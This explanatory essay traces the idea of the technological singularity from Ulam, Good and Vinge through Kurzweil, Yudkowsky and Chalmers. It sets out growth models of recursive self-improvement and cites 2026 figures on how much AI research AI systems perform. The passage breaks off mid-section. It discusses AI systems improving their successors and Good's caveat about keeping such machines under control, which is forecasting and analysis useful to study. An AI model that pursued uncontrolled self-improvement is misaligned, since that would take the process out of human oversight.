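# The technological singularity: AI surpassing human intelligence, and definitions that add human emotion

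## What does "the technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), goes beyond human prediction or control. In the standard definition, AI surpasses human intelligence and keeps improving itself, and from then on the world changes faster than people can follow. Some rival definitions center on human emotion, or on the union of human and machine minds, instead of machine intelligence.

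People sometimes use three related terms as if they meant "singularity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, including its own successors, and each gain helps produce the next. Each term covers only part of the idea, and one can believe in any of them while doubting the rest.

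### The mathematical meaning

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a defined value. The function 1/x has one at zero, because division by zero is undefined. Some equations for growth also have singularities, though the equation for exponential growth does not.

Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own size, so dx/dt = x. The solution is e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth, the kind that compound interest produces. The quantity doubles every 0.69 units of time and reaches about 2.7 × 10^43 by t = 100, but it is still finite at any given time.

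Now let the quantity grow at a rate equal to the *square* of its size, so that dx/dt = x². Rearranging gives dx/x² = dt, and integrating both sides gives −1/x = t + C. Since x = 1 at t = 0, C = −1, so x = 1/(1 − t). At t = 1 the denominator is zero and the function has no value.

| Time t | Exponential growth, e^t | Growth with dx/dt = x², 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
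| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.716 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.718 | undefined |

The difference comes from the doubling times. An exponential takes the same time to double every time. With the squared equation, going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, 2 to 4 takes a quarter, and 4 to 8 takes an eighth. These intervals add up to exactly 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time.

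No real quantity becomes infinite, so when an equation like this describes something in the world, it must stop applying at or before the blow-up at t = 1. We can't use it to predict what happens next. Physicists use "singularity" in a similar way for the centre of a black hole. According to Stephen Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down there.

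So when people began applying the word to technology, it already suggested both runaway speed and the failure of prediction, though a person can expect either without the other. Whether AI progress would follow either of the curves above depends on how self-improvement works.

### From von Neumann's remark to Good's machine

The oldest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and daily life were changing faster and faster. The trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living in the ways they were used to.

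The whole passage is a single sentence in Ulam's words, and it does not mention thinking machines. Ulam does not make clear which of the two men came up with "singularity". They may have meant it as a professional joke. In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point around which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. On the next page, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting political events as a sort of "analytic continuation", the standard technique for extending a function beyond its original region. But Ulam does not explain "essential singularity", and it would be unwise to build a theory on the phrase.

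The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. He concluded that people would not need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine.

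Good attached a condition to that last sentence: the machine has to be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, for instance, ends the sentence just before it. The same collection includes his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century and transform society in an unimaginable way. He was wrong about the century but closer on the design, since he expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

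Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires, since the machine would only have to beat everyone at designing machines, not at everything. A system with no gift for poetry or diplomacy could start the same loop if it were good enough at AI research. An intelligence explosion could therefore, in principle, begin before anyone had built a machine that Good would have called ultraintelligent.

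### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave the idea its present name. In a later interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He put it into print in a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

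Vinge was partly complaining as a novelist. He thought the prospect of superhuman minds had made it impossible to write a realistic story set more than a century ahead, unless the writer included a nuclear war in between to hold back progress and keep the world intelligible.

Vinge used the word in the physicist's sense, as a limit on what we can see. Discussing von Neumann's remark in that interview, he agreed that they had both expected an unknowable future, but he gave a different reason for it. He thought technology would create something smarter than a human being, and that the creative impetus would then no longer come from us.

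Vinge gave his fullest statement of the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Someone had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that range remain.

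Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why smarter minds would make such a difference. Animals adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because each possibility has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. It would also create still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale, which is the loop Good described.

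Vinge thought speed mattered less than the kind of mind. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly" superhuman, and a mind of a better kind "strongly" superhuman. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. The example is only an intuition, but it explains why he thought the future would be opaque as well as hectic. It also explains why he would not count a rush of ordinary inventions as a singularity. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, society would only have a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

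Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

1. Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. Interfaces between computers and people become so intimate that the users may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biological science finds ways to improve the natural human intellect.

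Only the first route, computers, leaves people out. A network with its users and a person with an intimate interface both combine human and machine, and biological enhancement works on humans alone. So the idea that the singularity might happen *through* people was there from the start. Vinge called this path intelligence amplification, which means raising human mental ability with tools, networks, interfaces or biology instead of building a separate AI, and he thought it might be easier. He argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on ourselves should be easier than first working out what we are and then constructing it from nothing. He also guessed that the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might reach the singularity before anything else.

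Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work that further improvement required. The world would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably remember this period as a golden age and also as the end of progress.

### Kurzweil's two dates

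Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, did more than anyone to popularize the term, and he also changed its meaning. The first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, available from the Kurzweil Library as *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the singularity as a period, rather than a moment, when technological change becomes so rapid and its effects so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life.

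Kurzweil arrived at the idea of a singularity by extrapolation. Under his "law of accelerating returns", technology evolves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He estimated that the pace of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He quoted von Neumann in support, though the words are Ulam's.

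Kurzweil's curves have no singularity in the mathematical sense. They are exponential, and even the "double exponential" growth he saw in computing, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially, gives a finite number on every date. He conceded this, but claimed that growth would be steep enough to *look* vertical, at least to people who had not enhanced their own brains.

Kurzweil made the exception for enhanced people central to his definition in a sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He expects nanotechnology to extend human brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, so that people merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He now uses "the singularity" to mean this merger. For him the word is a metaphor, like Vinge's wall, for our present inability to comprehend so radical a shift, but he thinks people will enhance their minds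 quickly enough to adapt as it happens.

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to come around 2045. The Hungarian news site ma.hu, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), reported in September that he was keeping to both dates. According to the publisher's summary of the 2024 book, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s, and people will be able to connect their brains directly with AI by 2045. On that timetable, the singularity as usually defined would happen in the 2030s. Kurzweil puts it at 2045 because his definition requires people to merge with AI. People who quote 2045 as the year when machines overtake us are therefore applying his date to a different definition.

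As evidence that the world is on schedule, Kurzweil reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the sequel as it had in 2005. That is a doubling every sixteen or seventeen months, which supports his claim about computing. But the figure measures the price of computation, so he needs a further argument to draw conclusions about machine intelligence, and another to predict a merger with human brains.

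### Three schools that do not agree

By 2007, people were mixing these distinct ideas together in popular discussion. In an essay that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about this "Singularity paste" and separated the ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The accelerating-change school, where he placed Kurzweil, observes that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. It argues that this is too little, because technological advances speed up later ones. In its strong form, the school holds that change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

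Yudkowsky called Vinge's view the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. In this view, all progress so far has come from human brains, and once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. In the strong version, you would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after such a mind is created is absolutely unpredictable.

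Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school, which holds that intelligence produces technology, and that if technology can produce greater intelligence, this creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises far past the human level before it reaches physical limits.

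Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099. Under the strong event-horizon claim, the forecaster cannot know what will happen that late, and under the strong explosion claim, progress would be much faster than forecast, because minds that run at the speed of transistors would be doing the research by then. The strong explosion and event-horizon claims also conflict with each other, since "intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits" is a prediction about the time after the horizon.

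Of the three strong claims, absolute unpredictability looks the weakest. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. He was right that you would have to play at its level to know where it would move. But a beginner could have predicted losing to Deep Blue, and for many purposes that is the prediction that matters. Vinge did not hold to absolute unpredictability. In another version of his essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) made specific predictions about strongly superhuman minds, expecting them to communicate at bandwidths far higher than speech and to copy and merge pieces of themselves.

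Yudkowsky also proposed that any new definition be tested by asking what follows from it. He applied this test to an older definition, in which the singularity is the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. If nothing follows from that definition, it identifies a date without showing why the date is interesting.

### Four claims under one word

Yudkowsky sorted writers by how they argue. Sorting them by what they predict is just as useful, because "the singularity" can mean at least four separate claims: that AI passes the human level, that AI improves itself, that the future becomes unpredictable, and that humans and machines merge.

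| | AI passes human level | AI improves itself | The future becomes unpredictable | Humans and machines merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam, reporting von Neumann | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, because technology accelerates | Not mentioned |
| Good | Yes, by a wide margin | Yes; this is the core of the argument | Yes, society changes unimaginably | Not part of the argument |
| Vinge | Yes, or enhanced humans do | Yes, greater minds create greater minds | Yes; the black-hole image expresses this | Possible, as one way to get there |
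| Kurzweil | Yes, by 2029 | Technology in general speeds up its own progress | Only for minds at the present level | Yes; this is the singularity itself |

None of the four claims guarantees another. AI could pass the human level and then stall, if each improvement proved harder to find than the last. AI could take over the work of improving AI while remaining worse than people at much else, as the gap in Good's argument allows. The future could become unpredictable, which is all that Ulam's sentence requires, without any superhuman mind. And people could connect their brains to computers without becoming more intelligent than a person using a good computer.

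The claims also call for different evidence. Researchers can test whether AI matches people at particular tasks, and they can try to measure how much AI speeds up its own development. Unpredictability is harder to test, because forecasts often fail for ordinary reasons. Whether a merger has happened depends on what counts as a single mind. It therefore makes sense to ask anyone who says the singularity has begun, or never will, which of the four claims they mean.

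### Intelligence, emotion and consciousness

Three more terms cause confusion when the discussion turns to human feeling. *Intelligence*, in this debate, is the ability to solve problems and achieve goals across many kinds of situation. *Emotion* covers states such as fear, anger and joy, which in people involve changes in the body, attention and behaviour, and usually a feeling. *Consciousness* is subjective experience, which means there is something it is like to be the system.

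Intelligence, emotion and consciousness occur together in a healthy adult, but they don't have to. A chess program can beat a grandmaster, and few people think it dreads losing. Software can detect anger in a caller's voice without being angry. A person lying in the sun with nothing on their mind is conscious but isn't solving any problems.

The founding texts are not always clear about the difference between intelligence and consciousness. Vinge wrote of machines that are "awake" and networks that "wake up", which suggests consciousness, although his argument needs only intelligence. Good's loop would work even if the machines felt nothing, since they only have to design better machines. Kurzweil, in the Kurzweil Library chapter, predicted that technology would come to include the emotional and moral intelligence of the human brain. That is a prediction about emotional *ability*, such as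 reading a mood and responding well to it, which a machine could have without having feelings.

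## How would AI improve itself faster and faster?

AI research differs from most research because its product may be able to do the research. A better AI system might help design the next one, which might help even more with the one after that. I. J. Good thought this loop would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion. He did not explain why the loop should speed up rather than slow down, and most of the later argument is about that question.

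### The argument, premise by premise

In Good's loop, the first machine that is better than people at designing machines can improve on anything people designed, including itself, and each successor can do the same. By this reasoning, the machines keep improving, but an explosion also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. If successive machines scored 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each would beat the last, but none would ever reach 2.

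The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that critics could attack it one step at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. Unless a "defeater" intervenes, people will build AI before long.
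2. AI+ will follow soon after AI, with the same proviso.
3. AI++ will follow soon after AI+, again with that proviso.

If all three hold, AI++ will arrive before too long unless a defeater prevents it. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claim was much weaker than Kurzweil's timetable. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers did not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be almost true by definition.

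Chalmers called the claim that there will be human-level AI the equivalence premise, and supported it with an argument from brain emulation. The argument holds that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would count as AI. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, reply that such a simulation might have no real understanding or consciousness. Chalmers set that dispute aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life. AI developers have instead trained neural networks on very large amounts of data, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

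The extension premise is that human-level AI would lead to AI more intelligent than every human. Chalmers accepts it because he thinks people would probably build human-level AI by an "extendible" method, one that gives better results when they improve it. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents can't get a cleverer child by doing more of the same. Training a neural network does seem extendible, because developers can use more computing power or better algorithms, and nothing about the human level suggests that the method should stop working there.

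The amplification premise, the step from AI+ to AI++, could fail if each gain in intelligence is smaller than the last. To rule this out, Chalmers needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent can design a successor that is again 10% more intelligent, the gains compound. If the successor is only 5% more intelligent, and the next one 2.5%, the gains shrink toward zero. Philosophy can't settle which of these is true of AI research.

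Chalmers also separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which AI thinks faster but not necessarily better. He quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of research work and human-level AI systems take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year, then in six months, then in three. The intervals add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. Chalmers accepted that infinite speed is physically impossible, but he thought humans are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so speed and intelligence could both rise far beyond ours before reaching them.

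Yudkowsky's later work dropped both his date of 2021 and the argument from hardware trends. The arithmetic also assumes that faster chips require only faster thinking, but people still have to build the factories that make them.

### A simple growth model

Economists have a standard equation for research that builds on its own results. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take it from the economist Charles Jones and apply it to AI. With S for the level of software and R for research effort, it reads:

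dS/dt = c · R^λ · S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and c is a constant. "Software" here means the efficiency of AI algorithms, so if S doubles, developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means S doubled about every nine months.

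The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress extra effort produces. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times the effort, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If β is 1, the last factor is S^0, which equals 1, so a fixed team adds the same absolute amount to S every month, and that amount is a shrinking percentage of S. If the team's first doubling takes six months, its second takes a year and its third takes two.

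In ordinary industries people do the research, so R doesn't depend on S, and companies keep growth going by hiring. The explosion argument changes this. Once AI does all the research, better software means that the same computers can run more AI researchers, or faster ones. R is then proportional to S, and we can replace R with S in the equation and absorb the constants into a new one, k:

dS/dt = k · S^(1+λ−β)

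Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, k · S^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as S rises, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, S grows exponentially, with every doubling taking the same time. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as S rises, and progress slows even if AI does all of its own research.

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and so divides the time to the next doubling by the same number. If β = 1, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before when λ = 1.2, and about 1.15 times as long when λ = 0.8.

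| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd doubling | 6.9 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| 5th doubling | 10.4 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| 10th doubling | 20.9 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| 20th doubling | 7 years | 6 months | 13 days |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 121 months | 60 months | 35 months |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | No limit | No limit | 46 months |

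Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At λ = 1.2, that takes just under three years, and all further doublings would have to fit into the following year. The doubling times add up to 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. This is the same kind of blow-up as dx/dt = x², but milder because the exponent is 1.2 instead of 2.

The three columns would be hard to tell apart in the first year, because by the second doubling they differ by less than two months, and real measurements of AI progress are much noisier than that. The timing of the blow-up also depends on the size of the gap between λ and β. At λ = 1.05 progress still accelerates without limit, but the blow-up comes after about 176 months, more than fourteen years. A person could therefore have good evidence that the loop accelerates and none that it will transform the world in a year.

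### What the model leaves out

The equation treats research as thinking alone, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, which need chips and electricity. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for thinking and coding and five for waiting while an experiment runs. An AI that does the thinking and coding twelve times as fast would finish the project in 5.4 days, or about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even an infinitely fast AI would need five days. Researchers can shorten the wait by designing smaller experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

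Cunningham and colleagues add several such bottlenecks to their model. If AI agents can do most of the research process but lack the taste to choose between projects, human labour limits the whole process. A shortage of good data, or of computing power for experiments or training, could do the same. In their terms, the effect of a shortage depends on how strongly the inputs complement each other. A shortage of chips slows the loop only a little if intelligence can substitute for them, but if every idea needs its own large experiment, more intelligence mostly adds to the queue of ideas waiting to be tested.

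λ and β also needn't stay constant. If the easy improvements run out, β rises, and a loop that began by accelerating will fade. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider it likely that the strength of the loop will change in this way. There must also be some limit to S, because no algorithm can do useful work with no computation at all.

The model holds computing power fixed, but better AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips, which would speed up growth. This second feedback loop is slower, since factories and power stations take years to build, but it eases the shortages.

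*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, simulates the fixed-hardware case. Computing power for experiments stays constant while better AI supplies more research labour, which improves the software and so produces better AI. The results depend partly on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, and on the returns to further research after that. The initial jump can be large even if returns are low. For example, AI could make software research five times as fast on the day it took over, and the pace could then decline from that higher level.

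### Are the returns high enough?

Researchers have to estimate λ and β from the history of software, by comparing how much effort went into a field with how fast its algorithms improved. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on past evidence, software progress does not accelerate by itself when the number of human researchers stays constant. It is still unclear whether it would accelerate if AI systems did research too.

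Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, finds signs of increasing returns but considers them very uncertain, because the data are weak and the models leave out important parts of the process. It proposes experiments to reduce that uncertainty. Published estimates therefore allow λ to be either above or below β, and the table above shows how much the outcome depends on which is true.

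Cunningham and colleagues tried a more direct calculation with current data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. On their calibration, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents came into use.

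Those numbers are far apart when compounded over a year. Epoch AI estimates that the index has recently risen by 14 points a year. At 9% a point, a year's progress would make AI research about 3.3 times as productive, and at 15% a point, about 7 times. The threshold is so high because "self-sustaining" here excludes any growth in human labour or training computing power, both of which have been growing fast.

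The 9% estimate comes from AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them, and people are often poor judges of that. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as back-of-the-envelope. They also find that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. It is still the best estimate available, and it implies that the loop probably does not explode now.

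*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies an idea from the study of epidemics to AI. The reproduction number is how many people each infected person infects, and an outbreak grows if it is above 1. The equivalent for AI compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving itself with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether the number is above 1. A company could make very fast progress with a number below 1 by spending heavily on researchers and chips. The number could also pass 1 before anyone noticed a change of pace.

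### How much AI research does AI do?

Two leading AI companies now publish figures on AI's role in its own development. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude carries out.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, fully autonomous work. At AL3, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem and develop, test and deploy a solution on its own.

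To apply the scale, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 staff tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them under 542 headings at different levels of detail, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned it a level on the scale.

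By this measure, 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Claude was therefore assessing its own work. Anthropic presents the index as a prototype and wants outside evaluators to check such figures. It would be useful to know how often human raters agree with Claude's ratings. The 26% is also a share of tasks, which may differ from AI's share of progress. If people still do the work that produces the breakthroughs, 26% overstates the strength of the loop. The rise from under 1% in six months is less affected by these problems, as long as the company used the same method for both dates.

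OpenAI measures something different, namely how often its agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, describes the method. An AI classifier goes through sessions in which researchers gave tasks to coding agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out the sessions where the outcome is unclear. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled "The jagged frontier", compares March with October 2026:

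| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work, March | 23% |
| 2–4 hours of human work, October | 46% |
| 4–8 hours of human work, March | 13% |
| 4–8 hours of human work, October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The last three rows show why a single percentage for "AI research" can mislead. Watching a training run for problems is useful, but it doesn't improve the next model the way a new algorithm does. OpenAI also acknowledges that researchers changed what they delegated as the agents improved, so part of the upward trend may reflect a different mix of tasks. That could bias the figures in either direction, since researchers might delegate harder tasks as they gain trust in the agents, or learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

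The amount of AI labour has grown faster than its success rate. In mid-August, according to the September report, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Yet over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed a person to step in at least once, and high-level planning was only a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

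People also still supply most of the ideas. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the Russian technology site ixbt.com reports that OpenAI's researchers credited humans with most of the core ideas behind the company's latest models. Those working on the later stages of training and on safety credited humans with all of them. Some who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage, said they had developed ideas together with the company's agent, Codex. One of them felt more capable than the AI of judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

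The writer Ramez Naam draws a less dramatic conclusion from the same data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he examines how long a task can be for AI to still complete it 80% of the time. Forecasters often rely on benchmarks, which suggest many hours. Naam calculates that for real work inside the companies, the figure is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks that a program can grade, but everyday research is untidy.

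Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as a measure of how well AI can do a job. But an 80% success rate is a demanding standard for a tool whose mistakes often do little harm. A researcher who can start several attempts at once and throw away the bad ones may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. The size of the gain depends on how long it takes to tell the good attempts from the bad.

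### From faster researchers to faster progress

The explosion argument depends on how much all this AI labour speeds up AI progress. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

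On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though it considers that share very uncertain.

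The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look better. Readers can't inspect most of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed much of what METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. His worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers must largely trust METR for the most important measurement in this debate.

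Naam mentions a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. This leaves open how much AI contributed. In the growth model, a rise in R speeds up S equally whether it comes from a bigger budget or better AI, but a rise that comes from the budget lasts only as long as the budget keeps growing.

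Even on METR's reading, Anthropic's account differs strikingly from that of its employees. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. Measures of output are also flawed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain because it ignores quality.

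Even if researchers became many times faster, AI progress would speed up by less, because their chips would not get faster too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses the effect of an Anthropic model released to selected organizations in April 2026, guesses that research staff would have to work about 5 times as fast for overall progress to double. It interprets the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress as implying about 8 times. Anthropic's own estimate implied something like 40 times, which Redwood Research thinks is far too high.

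We can turn those guesses into values of λ. If 5 times the labour gives twice the progress, then 5^λ = 2, and λ is about 0.43. For 8 times the labour λ is 0.33, and for 40 times it is 0.19. These values are for labour alone, with computing power held fixed, as it would be in a software-only explosion. Progress would then accelerate only if β were lower than λ, which means that improvements would have to get harder to find quite slowly. Historical estimates of β usually come from periods when staff and computing power grew together, so we can't compare them directly with these values. But anyone who expects an explosion on fixed hardware has to explain why β should be that low.

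### Thorstad: the growth assumptions are implausible

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most sustained academic case against the idea, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that this claim depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom don't defend it successfully. Two of the reasons are that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part.

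There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. In a 2020 study, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going as it had in the early 1970s. Exponential progress in chips therefore required an ever larger research effort. They found similar declines in research productivity in agriculture and medicine.

Defenders of the explosion argument can accept all these findings, because the argument already includes diminishing returns, which β measures. Chips did not do the research that improved them, so companies had to recruit the extra effort from a limited supply of people. If AI does the research, each improvement brings extra research effort with it. A study of human researchers can't establish whether that effort would grow quickly enough to overcome diminishing returns.

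This reply keeps an explosion possible, but it concedes a good deal to Thorstad. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, and Chalmers's proportionality thesis needs evidence, since it amounts to assuming that returns don't diminish too fast. Because the target is an increase of several orders of magnitude, λ would also have to stay at or above β through many doublings, even as the best ideas are used up and the slowest parts of the process take up a growing share of the time.

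Thorstad's objections are less of a problem for a weaker claim, that the loop could accelerate for a while and then fade. If it accelerated for five doublings, software would become 32 times as efficient, possibly within a couple of years. That wouldn't be a singularity in Thorstad's sense, and 32 times the efficiency doesn't mean 32 times the intelligence. But people living through it might not be able to tell it from a true explosion at the time.

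### Allen: the complexity brake

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has different critics from Good's argument because it is a different kind of claim. Good described a mechanism that would begin when machines became capable enough, while Kurzweil described a pattern he saw throughout the history of technology, with people doing the inventing until now. In the growth model, steady exponential progress requires either that λ exactly equals β or that outside effort keeps growing. Kurzweil relied partly on outside effort, since he argued that a successful technology attracts more money and talent. His law therefore depends partly on that money and talent continuing to grow.

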